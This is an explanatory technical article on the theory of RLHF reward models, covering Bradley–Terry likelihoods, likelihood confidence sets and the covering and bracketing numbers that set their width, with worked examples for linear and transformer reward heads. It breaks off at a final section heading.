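# Covering and bracketing numbers of transformer reward models and the width of likelihood confidence sets

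## Reward models, human comparisons and likelihood confidence sets

A reward model is a function that scores a response to a prompt. Developers of large language models fit reward models to human comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores more highly, so errors in the reward model carry over to the chatbot.

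A finite number of comparisons never determines the reward completely, because many scoring functions explain the same choices about equally well. Theoretical work on RLHF therefore often keeps every function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. In the standard proofs, the allowed gap in fit depends on the size of the class of functions from which the learner may choose. The usual measures of that size are covering numbers and bracketing numbers, which roughly count how many functions in the class differ noticeably from one another. The count is modest for linear functions of a few features. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, are harder to handle because a transformer reward model may have billions of adjustable weights and only about a million comparisons to learn from.

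### How a language model becomes a reward model

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. In a language model, a last layer called the unembedding converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A reward model outputs a single number instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the reward models behind OpenAI's InstructGPT replace the unembedding layer with a projection that outputs one scalar. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar design, with a small linear head on top of the final hidden state. The reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which start from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, take the score from the hidden state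 of the token that ends the response.

A linear reward head adds only 4,096 weights to a model with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and all the other weights come from pretraining. Developers can keep training those pretrained weights on the comparisons or freeze them. *OR Else* (2026), for example, freezes a Llama model with a nominal one billion parameters and trains only a head of about one million. The choice greatly affects the size of the reward model class.

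### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from choices one needs an assumption about how rewards produce them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, response a beats response b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(a) is the reward of response a given its prompt, and σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 raises that chance to 95 percent.

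Suppose there are n comparisons, and write aᵢ for the response that won comparison i and bᵢ for the one that lost. The log-likelihood of a reward r is the logarithm of the probability that r assigns to all n outcomes together:

L(r) = log σ(r(a₁) − r(b₁)) + … + log σ(r(aₙ) − r(bₙ)).

All logarithms are natural, so L is measured in nats. It is never positive, and values nearer to zero mean a better fit. Reward-model training minimises −L(r)/n, the average loss per comparison, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as logistic regression on reward differences. A function that gives every response the same score assigns probability 1/2 to each response in a pair, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.693, per comparison.

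The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves L unchanged, and so does adding any amount that depends only on the prompt, as long as both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A single response's score is therefore meaningful only relative to another response's score.

The Bradley–Terry model is a simplification. If half the annotators like short answers and half like long ones, their pooled choices may not follow any single reward function. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model as a local approximation to a more complicated feedback process, useful because it yields a simple loss.

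### The maximum-likelihood reward and its neighbours

Write R for the reward class, the set of reward functions that the learner is allowed to choose from. With a transformer of fixed architecture, R contains one function for each setting of the trainable weights (different settings sometimes give the same function). The maximum-likelihood estimate, or MLE, is the member of R with the largest log-likelihood, written r̂. The likelihood confidence set adds the near misses:

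C(ζ) = { r in R : L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ }.

The number ζ is the width of the set. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses this form of set for preference data. At ζ = 0 the set contains only the best fit, r̂, and any rewards that tie with it. At ζ = 3 it contains every reward under which the observed choices are at least e^(−3) times (about one twentieth) as probable as under r̂.

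A hypothetical example with one prompt and three responses, U, V and W, illustrates the likelihood confidence set. Annotators compare U with V eight times and prefer U six times. They compare W with U twice and prefer W both times. The class of reward models has three members.

| Candidate | Rewards of U, V, W | Log-likelihood | Shortfall from the best | In the set at ζ = 1 | In the set at ζ = 3 |
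|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1, 0, 2 | −5.13 | 0 | yes | yes |
| r₂ | 1, 0, 0 | −7.13 | 2.00 | no | yes |
| r₃ | 0, 1, 0 | −9.89 | 4.76 | no | no |

The first two candidates agree about U and V, where there is a fair amount of evidence. They disagree about W, where there is very little. The whole shortfall of r₂ comes from the two comparisons that involved W, and two comparisons could easily have gone the way they did by chance. So the wider set leaves the standing of W open, while r₃, which contradicts the better-tested ranking of U over V, drops out at both widths. (With so few data the wider set is generous: r₂ fits slightly worse than coin-tossing, which scores −6.93.)

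### Why keep a set at all

Someone who trusts r₁ alone will have the chatbot answer with W every time, based on two comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that more data does not always correct this kind of mistake. They constructed a problem with four possible actions and a particular sampling scheme. In this problem, the policy (a rule for choosing responses) that is greedy for the MLE falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while a cautious policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In their simulations, with 10 to 500 samples and 100 repetitions at each size, the estimated reward converged in the directions that the data covered, but the greedy policy still performed badly. They connect this failure to a 2022 finding by Gao and co-workers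 that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy trains against a learned reward.

The cautious method is pessimism, in which the planner values each policy by the least favourable reward in the confidence set and picks the policy whose worst case is best. Because a single score has no meaning on its own, Zhan and colleagues subtract the reward of a reference policy, typically one of the policies that generated the data, before taking the worst case. In the example, suppose the reference policy always answers U, the response that appears in all ten comparisons. At ζ = 3, W gains 1 over U under r₁ and loses 1 under r₂, so its worst case is −1. V loses 1 under both. The planner therefore stays with U. At ζ = 1, the set contains only r₁, so the planner switches to W.

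The subtraction can change the planner's choice. Adding 5 to every score in r₂ leaves its likelihood unchanged, but without the subtraction, the worst-case scores would then be 1 for U, 0 for V and 2 for W. The planner would choose W because of a constant that cannot be determined from comparisons.

An optimistic planner instead acts on the most favourable reward in the set, which in the example means trying W. This makes sense only if annotators can then compare the new responses. The chatbot gains if W deserves its high score, and otherwise the new comparisons will soon exclude r₁ from the set. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents an exploration algorithm of this kind for preference data. In each round, the algorithm discards policies that look clearly inferior, runs the pair with the greatest remaining uncertainty, and collects a preference between the results.

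Both planners depend on ζ, which sets the width of the confidence set. If the set is too narrow, it may leave out the true reward, and then neither caution nor exploration is justified. If it is too wide, it contains, for almost any change to the reference policy, a reward under which that change is worse, so a pessimistic planner stays near the reference policy however many comparisons it has.

No one lists the members of such a set for a real reward model. Zhan and colleagues say their planning step is computationally hard in general and suggest turning the constraint into a penalty term. Zhu and colleagues point to heuristics for neural networks, including the regularisation in InstructGPT, which keeps the trained policy close to the original one. They see their analysis as a theoretical rationale for that practice. The confidence set is therefore a tool for proofs, but its width still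 determines how strong the proven guarantees are.

### Two assumptions about the reward class

Besides the Bradley–Terry model, the guarantees also require realizability, which means that the true reward r* belongs to R. If r* is outside R, the confidence set cannot contain it at any width, and the best fit in R only approximates it. Enlarging R makes realizability more plausible but widens the set. Realizability is hard to check for a large transformer because nobody can write down r* and compare it with the functions in R.

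Zhan and colleagues also assume that every reward in R lies between 0 and some maximum r_max. One reason for the bound is that the logistic curve flattens at large gaps. Gaps of 10 and 12 correspond to win rates of about 99.995 and 99.9994 percent, which are too close to distinguish with any realistic number of comparisons. Another reason is that if some function in an unbounded class ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying its scores by ever larger factors keeps improving the fit, so the MLE does not exist. An ordinary linear head does not enforce a useful bound, so the assumption adds a constraint to the architecture developers use.

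### From ellipsoids to likelihood thresholds

Zhu and colleagues worked with linear rewards. They remove the last layer of the pretrained network, freeze the rest, and use its output as d features, so that the reward is a weighted sum with d unknown weights. Their confidence set is an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood weights, thin in directions that the comparisons covered well and long in directions that they barely covered. Its squared radius shrinks like d/n, apart from constants, a term for the confidence level and a small regularisation term, so the size of the class already affects the radius through d. They acknowledge that InstructGPT also allowed the features to be trained, and say that they hold them fixed for simplicity.

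When the features change during training, there is no fixed list of features on which to build an ellipsoid. Zhan and colleagues instead define the set through the log-likelihood, which can be evaluated for any reward function, linear or not. They show that the members of the set are close to r* in that the squared error in the reward difference is small on average over the kind of pairs that annotators saw.

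Liu, Chung and colleagues had already used the threshold in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022), with an optimistic planner for agents that see only part of their surroundings. They trace the idea of building confidence sets from maximum likelihood to Lai's 1987 work on a simple gambling problem. Ellipsoids and thresholds both remain in use. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its ellipsoid as a relaxation of an earlier confidence set for maximum likelihood, and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) keeps the likelihood threshold.

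### A running example, and why the size of the class matters

To put numbers on these quantities, we fix a reward model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, 32 layers and hidden states of width 4,096, trained on n = 1 million comparisons. The layers and width are those of the 8B model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) runs that model in a 16-bit format. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, using the Bradley–Terry objective alone. Their final training set had 26 million curated pairs, of which about 1 million came from the first stage of curation, which involved human annotators. A preliminary 8B version had already passed the best earlier open reward model on their benchmarks after some 290,000 pairs.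 A million comparisons is therefore realistic, and it gives a ratio of 8,000 weights per comparison.

The width of the confidence set depends on the size of the model class because a larger class is more likely to contain a model that fits the data better than r* by chance. The set is useful only if it contains r*, so ζ must be at least as large as the margin by which the log-likelihood of r̂ exceeds that of r* on the comparisons used to select r̂. If r* generates the choices, the probability that a single model fixed before seeing the data beats r* by t nats or more is at most e^(−t), so a slack of 3 nats suffices at least 95 percent of the time. For a million such models, the same argument requires an additional log(1,000,000), or about 14 nats. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023) uses this argument to derive a threshold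 that contains the logarithm of the number of models. A class of transformers with real-valued weights contains infinitely many models, but most of them are nearly identical to others, so a covering or bracketing number can replace the infinite count with a finite one.

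## Covering and bracketing numbers of a preference model

Covers and sets of brackets both replace an infinite reward class with a finite list of functions. Each member of the class is close to at least one function in a cover, and lies between two functions in a set of brackets, one below it and one above.

### Definitions

Given a distance between functions and a scale ε, an ε-cover of a class is a set of functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of at least one of them. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover. Unless stated otherwise, the distance below is the uniform distance, which is the largest gap |r(y) − r′(y)| over all inputs y. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), which studies RLHF that starts from expert demonstrations, defines covers more generally for pseudometrics, which are distances that may be zero between two different functions.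 That generality is needed for preference data because different rewards can predict the same choices.

Zhan and colleagues place their brackets around the predicted choices, not around the rewards. Write P_r(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), and let P_r(b beats a) be the remaining probability. A bracket is a pair of functions l and u, each of which assigns one number to each outcome of every possible comparison. The bracket contains P_r if l ≤ P_r ≤ u for both outcomes of every comparison. Its width is at most ε if, for every comparison,

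[u(a beats b) − l(a beats b)] + [u(b beats a) − l(b beats a)] ≤ ε.

The bracketing number N_[](ε) is the smallest number of such brackets that together contain P_r for every r in R. Its logarithm, H(ε), is the bracketing entropy. The functions l and u need not be probability models, and usually the two numbers in l add up to less than 1 and the two in u add up to more than 1.

### A class with one weight

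A small example, not taken from the papers, illustrates both the covering and bracketing numbers. Suppose each response y has one feature x(y), which can take any value from −1 to 1, and its reward is r_w(y) = w·x(y), where the weight w is between −2 and 2.

Two such rewards differ most on a response with x = 1 or x = −1, where the gap is |w − w′|. Covering the class at scale η = 0.1 therefore means covering an interval of length 4 with pieces of length 0.2. This takes exactly 20 functions, with weights −1.9, −1.7 and so on up to 1.9, and the logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. At η = 0.01 the number rises to 200 and the logarithm to about 5.3. Each tenfold reduction in η adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

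The same 20 pieces give brackets. One piece contains the weights from 0 to 0.2. For a comparison with x(a) = 1 and x(b) = −1, the reward difference is 2w. As w increases from 0 to 0.2, the probability that a wins rises from 0.500 to 0.599, and the probability that b wins falls from 0.500 to 0.401. The lower function is therefore (0.500, 0.401) and the upper function is (0.599, 0.500). The width is 0.099 for each outcome and 0.197 in total. No other comparison gives a larger width in this piece.

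Other pieces give narrower brackets because the logistic curve is flatter at larger reward differences. The largest total width is about 0.10 for weights from 0.8 to 1.0 and about 0.05 for weights from 1.8 to 2.0. If we allow longer pieces at the ends of the range, 11 brackets of width 0.2 are enough, compared with 20 functions in the cover.

### From a cover of rewards to brackets of preferences

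For any reward class, a uniform bound on the difference between two reward functions also bounds the difference between their predicted preference probabilities. Suppose r and r′ differ by at most η on every response. They may differ in opposite directions on a and b, so r(a) − r(b) and r′(a) − r′(b) can be up to 2η apart. The slope of the logistic function, σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), is at most 1/4, so the two predicted probabilities differ by at most η/2. Wu and Sun (2023) also give the constant 1/4 for the Bradley–Terry model in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*.

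Now take an η-cover of the reward class. For each r′ in the cover, subtract η/2 from both predicted probabilities to get l, and add η/2 to both to get u. Each outcome then has width η, and the total width is 2η. Every reward within η of r′ has its preference model inside this bracket, so

N_[](2η) ≤ N(η), or equivalently H(ε) ≤ log N(ε/2).

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves the steps as separate lemmas, which hold for any increasing link function with a bounded slope. Taking the difference of two rewards doubles the width of a bracket, and applying the link function multiplies that width by at most the function's largest slope.

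Zhan and colleagues remark that covering and bracketing numbers are of the same order in this setting because a comparison has only two outcomes. In fact, the bracketing number at scale ε equals the uniform covering number of the win probabilities at scale ε/4, as long as the centres of the cover may be arbitrary functions. The two probabilities of a comparison add up to 1, so in a bracket of total width ε, the narrower of the two intervals limits both probabilities. That interval is at most ε/2 long, so its midpoint is within ε/4 of the probability predicted by any model in the bracket. Conversely, a function within ε/4 of a group of models gives a bracket of total width ε around them.

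The gap between the covering and bracketing numbers can grow with the number of outcomes. If a model predicts one of K outcomes and each probability may be off by δ in either direction, the total width of the bracket is 2Kδ. This construction therefore multiplies the error by 4 for a comparison, which has two outcomes, and by 200,000 for a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens.

### Brackets in Hellinger distance

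Proofs about maximum likelihood often measure the distance between two models by the square roots of their probabilities. If one model gives a win the probability p and another gives it q, their Hellinger distance is

√[(√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))²],

which some authors divide by √2. Square roots are convenient because the expected square root of a likelihood ratio never exceeds 1 when the data come from the model in the denominator, whereas the logarithm of the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

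Square roots are also steep near zero. Raising a probability from 0 to 0.000001 raises its square root to 0.001. Taking square roots can therefore widen an ordinary bracket from ε to √ε. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* has this loss in its bound for reward estimation. The proof leaves an error of 2√ε, so it takes ε = 1/n² to bring the error down to order 1/n. For a million comparisons, this means brackets of width 10⁻¹² rather than 10⁻⁶.

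Another way to control the steepness is to assume that every probability is at least some γ > 0. The same paper makes this assumption in its analysis of imitation learning, to control the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. For preferences, the assumption would give a loose bound. If reward differences can reach 10, the smallest probability is σ(−10), or about 0.000045. This lower bound and the earlier estimate of η/2 then guarantee only that rewards within η of each other have square-root probabilities within about 37η of each other.

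The logistic function makes the assumption unnecessary, because its slope shrinks along with its value. A direct calculation, again not from the papers, gives the slope of √σ as

σ′(t) / (2√σ(t)) = ½ √σ(t) (1 − σ(t)).

With s = √σ(t), the slope of √σ(t) is ½(s − s³). Its maximum is 1/(3√3), or about 0.192, at s = 1/√3, which corresponds to a win probability of one third. Reward differences that are 2η apart therefore give square roots of the win probabilities within 0.385η of each other, however small the probabilities are. This bound is almost a hundred times smaller than the estimate based on σ(−10).

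We build each bracket by moving the square root of each predicted probability down and up by 0.385η, stopping at zero, and squaring the results. On the square-root scale, the bracket is at most 0.77η wide for each outcome, so its Hellinger width is at most 1.09η. Because this bound is proportional to η, an argument like the one in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* can use a scale of order 1/n instead of 1/n² for Bradley–Terry preferences.

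### Different rewards, same preferences

A small cover of the rewards guarantees a small set of brackets for the preferences. The converse can fail badly, because the rewards in a reward class may differ greatly in ways that don't affect comparisons.

The extreme case is a prompt-dependent constant, which cancels in any comparison between responses to the same prompt. Fix a reward r₀ and m prompts, and let the class contain every function r₀ + c, where c depends only on the prompt and lies between 0 and 1. At scale η = 0.1, each prompt needs five values of c, so the cover has 5ᵐ members. With a million prompts, the logarithm of the cover's size is 1.6 million nats. But all these functions give the same predictions for such comparisons, so one bracket contains them all and the bracketing entropy is zero.

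In the general setting of Zhan and colleagues, the two members of a pair come from separate random draws and may start from different states. Their definition of a bracket covers all pairs, so the only shift in the reward that leaves every preference probability unchanged is a single constant added everywhere. The larger invariance is available only if the definition is limited to pairs that share a prompt, as the comparisons in RLHF do.

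Wu and Sun deal with the problem by measuring the complexity of the class of reward differences instead of the reward class itself. They point out that preference feedback cannot guarantee accurate rewards for individual steps. A similar fix is to choose a reference response for each prompt and subtract its reward from all the others. If the differences under two rewards agree within δ, so do the normalised rewards, and if the normalised rewards agree within η, the differences agree within 2η. Covering the normalised class is therefore equivalent to covering the class of differences, up to a factor of two in the scale. The error measure in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* is also unchanged by a constant shift in the reward, because when both responses come from the same policy, the mean squared error in the reward difference is twice the variance of r* − r̂.

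Saturation also means that different rewards can give nearly the same preference probabilities. Suppose each of m prompts has two responses, a bad one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 10 or 12. There are 2ᵐ such rewards, and any two of them differ by 2 on at least one prompt, so a cover at any scale below 1 needs 2ᵐ elements. But the probability that the good response wins differs by only 0.00004 between rewards 10 and 12, so a single bracket of width 0.0001 contains the whole class. This reduction depends on the scale, since brackets of width 0.000001 would again separate the two reward levels.

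Bounded rewards limit how much saturation can reduce the entropy. Let κ be the inverse of the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. If two models' win probabilities agree within δ, their reward differences agree within κδ. For differences up to 10, κ is about 22,000. In a class whose entropy grows like d log(1/ε), where d is the number of weights, saturation can therefore reduce the entropy by at most about log κ, or 10 nats, per weight. Removing a prompt-dependent constant, however, can eliminate the contribution of some weights entirely.

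A bound obtained by covering the rewards remains valid in all these cases, but it may be much larger than the preference data require.

### All inputs or only the observed sample

The uniform distance compares two reward functions on every possible input. For a language model, that includes every string that fits in the context window, most of them meaningless text that no annotator will see. A sample-based cover compares the functions only on the responses in the data, for example by their largest or root-mean-square gap. It never needs more functions than a uniform cover at the same scale and may need far fewer.

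Suppose a reward equals 1 if some feature between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Two different thresholds give rewards that differ by 1 on every response whose feature lies between them, so no finite list of rewards can cover this class uniformly at a scale below 1/2. But a sample of one million comparisons contains at most two million responses, which the thresholds can divide in at most 2,000,001 ways, so the logarithm of the sample-based covering number is at most about 14.5 nats. A network with very large weights can approximate such a jump, so the difference between uniform and sample-based covering numbers matters for neural networks as well.

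The theorems that determine the width of the confidence set use uniform bracketing numbers. Zhan and colleagues require brackets to be narrow on all pairs, and they use this version of the bracketing number in both their main theorem and the two lemmas behind it. Wu and Sun use uniform brackets for the reward differences, even though their proof defines the set of plausible rewards by error on the observed pairs only. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* also assumes uniform brackets.

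A sample-based covering number is not a direct substitute in these theorems, because their proofs apply a probability bound to each item on a list chosen before the data arrive, and a sample-based cover depends on the data. Other proofs can handle such covers, typically by comparing the sample with a second, imaginary sample, but they give separate theorems with their own constants. Some transformer covers built from weight norms are sample-based, so they do not automatically give a value for H(ε).

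The proof in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses the width of a bracket only through its average over the distribution of pairs. The bracket must still contain the model on every pair that could occur, but a width that is small on average would be enough for that argument. For the threshold class, if the feature has a continuous distribution, cutting its range into slices that each hold a share ε of the responses gives only about 1/ε brackets for the rewards, each with average width ε. Averaging helps less when the distribution is hard to describe, as it is for text, which is one reason to use uniform bounds.

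### Linear rewards

In the linear case, each response y has a vector φ(y) of d features with length at most R, and its reward is the inner product of φ(y) with a weight vector θ of length at most B. Zhan and colleagues show that the bracketing entropy of this class is at most of order d log(BR/ε). A short three-step proof using the slope bound for σ gives a version of this result with explicit constants.

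1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, two weight vectors at distance ρ give rewards that differ by at most Rρ on any response. A cover of the weight vectors at scale ρ = η/R is therefore an η-cover of the rewards.

2. To cover the weight vectors, choose as many of them as possible with every two more than ρ apart. Every other weight vector must lie within ρ of a chosen one, since otherwise it could join the collection. Balls of radius ρ/2 around the chosen vectors do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius B + ρ/2. Comparing volumes in d dimensions shows that there are at most (1 + 2B/ρ)ᵈ of them.

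3. Brackets of width ε require η = ε/2, and hence ρ = ε/(2R). Substituting this into the count gives

H(ε) ≤ d log(1 + 4BR/ε).

The proof by Zhan and colleagues uses exponentials instead of the slope of σ. Its last line covers the weights at scale 2 log 2 · ε/R, but the preceding inequality supports only log 2 · ε/(8R), which is 16 times finer. Correcting this doesn't change the order of the result, because the factor of 16 is inside the logarithm and adds only 2.8 nats per weight.

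Comparing volumes also gives a lower bound on the size of a cover of the rewards. If the features include vectors of length R in every direction, an η-cover needs at least (BR/η)ᵈ functions, so the dependence on d is unavoidable for such a class. For preferences, weights that only multiply features of the prompt need not be counted in d, because they cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

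In the running example, freezing the pretrained network and training only a linear head gives d = 4,096. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, so that BR = 5, the bound is about 31,000 nats at ε = 0.01. It is about 69,000 nats at ε = 10⁻⁶, which is 1/n for a million comparisons, and about 125,000 nats at ε = 10⁻¹², the scale that the square-root loss would require. Narrowing the brackets ten-thousandfold, from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶, therefore slightly more than doubles the bound. Doubling the number of weights doubles it at any fixed ε and BR.

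When the layers below the head are also trained, the volume count still applies to the larger set of weights, but the first step of the proof fails because the reward is no longer linear in the weights. The effect of a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through the later ones, so the proof for a transformer needs a bound on that growth in place of the factor R.

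## How the bracketing number sets the width

A likelihood confidence set should contain the true reward r* (coverage), and every other reward in it should predict the annotators' choices nearly as well as r* does (accuracy). Raising ζ helps coverage but hurts accuracy. The bracketing entropy H(ε) determines how large ζ must be for coverage and also adds directly to the error of the rewards in the set.

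### Coverage for a finite class

Take a reward r fixed before the data arrive, and consider one comparison. Let p be the true probability that response a wins and q the probability that r assigns to that outcome. The likelihood ratio of r to r* is q/p if a wins and (1 − q)/(1 − p) if b wins, so its expected value is

p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

If the comparisons are independent, the likelihood ratio for all n of them, e^(L(r) − L(r*)), also has expected value 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean 1 is at least 1/δ with probability at most δ. The probability that L(r) exceeds L(r*) by log(1/δ) nats or more is therefore at most δ.

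For a class of |R| rewards, allow each one a failure probability of δ/|R|. The probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ no reward in the class beats r* by more than

ζ = log(|R|/δ).

The maximum-likelihood reward r̂ is one of those rewards, so r* lies in C(ζ). This width does not depend on the number of comparisons.

### Coverage with brackets

The sum over rewards diverges for an infinite class. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by applying the argument to the upper functions of a finite set of brackets. If P_r lies below an upper function u, then the log-likelihood of r is at most the sum of log u over any observed outcomes. A threshold that bounds this sum for every upper function therefore also bounds the log-likelihood of every reward.

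An upper function is not a probability model, so its likelihood ratio can have an expected value above 1. The excess is small, however. The two values of the lower function add up to at most 1 because they lie below P_r, so the two values of u add up to at most 1 + ε. Over n comparisons the expected ratio is at most (1 + ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(nε). Markov's inequality and the sum over brackets then give

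ζ = H(ε) + log(1/δ) + nε.

Zhan and colleagues choose ε = 1/n, which makes the last term 1. They state the width as c · log(N_[](1/n)/δ) with an unspecified constant c. By the formula above, c can be very close to 1 when the entropy is large. For the running example's linear head of 4,096 weights, the entropy bound at this scale is about 69,000 nats, so the extra nat from the last term makes no practical difference.

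The choice ε = 1/n is convenient but not always the best. For a class with d weights and entropy d log(A/ε), where A is a constant, the sum H(ε) + nε is smallest at ε = d/n. For the linear head, this means brackets of width 0.004 instead of 0.000001. By our calculation, the entropy bound falls to about 35,000 nats and the term nε rises to about 4,100, so the width of the confidence set drops from 69,000 to 39,000 nats. The reduction is about d(log d − 1) nats for any number of comparisons. It has no practical value when d approaches n, because even the smaller width is then too large to exclude a reward that gives every response the same score.

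### Accuracy for a finite class

The likelihood ratio has an expected value of 1 however wrong r is, so coverage alone does not show that the set excludes bad rewards. Suppose a truly wins with probability 0.6 and r predicts 0.8. The log-likelihood ratio of r then falls by about 0.105 nats per comparison on average, so the ratio is tiny in a typical long sample. The mean stays at 1 only because of rare samples in which a wins unusually often and the ratio is enormous.

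Taking the square root of the ratio reduces the influence of those samples. Its expected value for one comparison is

√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) = 1 − h²/2,

where h is the Hellinger distance between the two predictions. In the example this is about 0.976. After 1,000 comparisons of the same kind, the expected square root is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so r has almost no chance of matching r*.

Let h(r)² denote the squared Hellinger distance between P_r and the true preference model, averaged over the distribution of pairs. For n independent comparisons, the expected square root of the likelihood ratio is at most e^(−n h(r)²/2). Markov's inequality and a sum over the class show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every r in R satisfies

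n h(r)² ≤ L(r*) − L(r) + 2 log(|R|/δ).

A member of C(ζ) falls short of r̂ by at most ζ, and r̂ fits at least as well as r* because r* belongs to the class. Hence L(r*) − L(r) is at most ζ, and

h(r)² ≤ [ζ + 2 log(|R|/δ)] / n.

The class size appears in this bound even when ζ = 0 and the set contains only the best fit. If ζ takes its coverage value of log(|R|/δ), the numerator is three times that value, so setting ζ to zero would remove only a third of it. Lowering the threshold without changing the rest of the argument therefore improves the guaranteed accuracy only a little.

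### Accuracy with brackets

An upper function u can again replace the rewards in its bracket, but the expected square root now depends on the distance from u to the truth, whereas we need the distance from P_r to the truth. For each comparison, a direct bound adds the Hellinger width of the bracket, which can be as large as √ε. This is why *Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses the scale 1/n².

For a parametric class, the finer scale raises the entropy from d log(An) to d log(An²), which at most doubles it if A is at least 1. If the entropy grew like 1/ε, the same change of scale would multiply it by n.

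Zhan and colleagues use ordinary L1 brackets at scale 1/n for accuracy as well. They take the accuracy lemma from two earlier papers and do not prove it again. A short calculation, not from their paper, confirms that this scale is enough. Write P* for the true preference model. For any non-negative function u on the two outcomes,

the sum of √(u P*) = ½ [1 + the sum of u − h²(u, P*)].

The sum of u is at most 1 + ε. The triangle inequality gives h²(P_r, P*) ≤ 2h²(u, P*) + 2h²(u, P_r), and h²(u, P_r) is at most ε. The expected square root is therefore at most 1 + ε − h²(P_r, P*)/4, which contains ε itself and not √ε. The rest of the argument is the same as for a finite class, and it gives

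h(r)² ≤ [2ζ + 4H(ε) + 4 log(1/δ) + 4nε] / n

for every r in the confidence set. If ζ has the smallest value that the coverage proof allows, the right-hand side is 6[H(ε) + log(1/δ) + nε]/n. The factor for a finite class is 3, so the use of brackets doubles it. Zhan and colleagues measure the error by the squared L1 distance, which is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, so the corresponding constant in their bound can be 24.

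The squared error in a win probability never exceeds the squared Hellinger distance, so this bound also limits the root-mean-square error in the win probability. For the linear head with a million comparisons and δ = 0.05, the limit at ε = 1/n is 0.64, which is vacuous because always predicting 1/2 gives an error of at most 0.5. At the better scale, ε = d/n, the limit is 0.48, which is barely informative. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 32 million comparisons.

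Zhan and colleagues then convert errors in win probabilities into errors in reward differences, which multiplies the error by κ, the inverse of the smallest slope of the link function.

### A sharper bound from many scales

The term nε covers the worst case, in which the upper function of a bracket gains the bracket's full width on every comparison. The whole class therefore needs equally fine brackets, although coarse ones would be enough to rule out rewards far from the truth.

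The classical theory of maximum likelihood, for which Zhan and colleagues cite van de Geer's 2000 book, uses a sharper method called chaining. It approximates each model by a coarse bracket, then by a finer one inside it, and so on. If two models are at Hellinger distance u, the difference between their log-likelihoods fluctuates around its mean by about u√n. When there are e^(H(u)) brackets at scale u, a union bound over about that many steps from one bracket to the next raises the largest fluctuation to about u√(n H(u)). Adding these contributions over all scales gives √n times an integral of √H(u).

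A model at Hellinger distance ρ from the truth falls behind r* by at least nρ² nats on average. It can catch up only if the fluctuations are of the same size. The critical distance is therefore the smallest ρ for which

∫ √H(u) du ≤ c √n ρ², with u running from about ρ² to ρ,

where c is a constant and H now counts brackets in Hellinger distance. The integral can stop near ρ² because narrower brackets change the total log-likelihood by less than nρ². Up to constants, the maximum-likelihood reward lies within ρ of the truth with high probability, and its log-likelihood exceeds that of r* by at most about nρ². A width of that order is therefore enough for coverage, and it keeps the rewards in the set within a distance of order ρ.

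For entropies that grow like d log(A/u), the integral is about ρ√(d log(A/ρ)), and the width is of order

d log(A √(n/d)).

The best single scale gives d log(An/d) + d, so chaining reduces the logarithm by at most about half, and the unspecified constants could easily offset this. A further refinement is to count only the models near the truth. A ball of radius ρ in d dimensions needs about (ρ/u)ᵈ brackets at scale u, so the logarithm of n disappears and the width is of order d.

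The gain is much larger when the entropy grows like 1/u², as it does for some classes defined by the norms of the weights. Take H(u) = 1/u² and n = 1 million:

- At the scale 1/n, the entropy is 10¹² nats, far more than the log-likelihood of any reasonable reward.
- The best single scale is ε = (2/n)^(1/3), or about 0.013. The width is then about 18,900 nats, and in general it grows like n^(2/3).
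- The entropy integral is log(1/ρ). With c = 1, the critical ρ² is about 0.0029 and the width about 2,900 nats. In general it grows like √n times log n.

The true constant would change the last of these figures, but the difference in growth is reliable. It means that the average slack per comparison shrinks like n^(−1/2), up to a logarithm, instead of n^(−1/3). For Bradley–Terry preferences, the Hellinger width of a bracket is at most a constant times the distance between rewards, so we can use a bound on the size of a uniform cover of the rewards directly in the integral.

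### When earlier answers determine the next comparison

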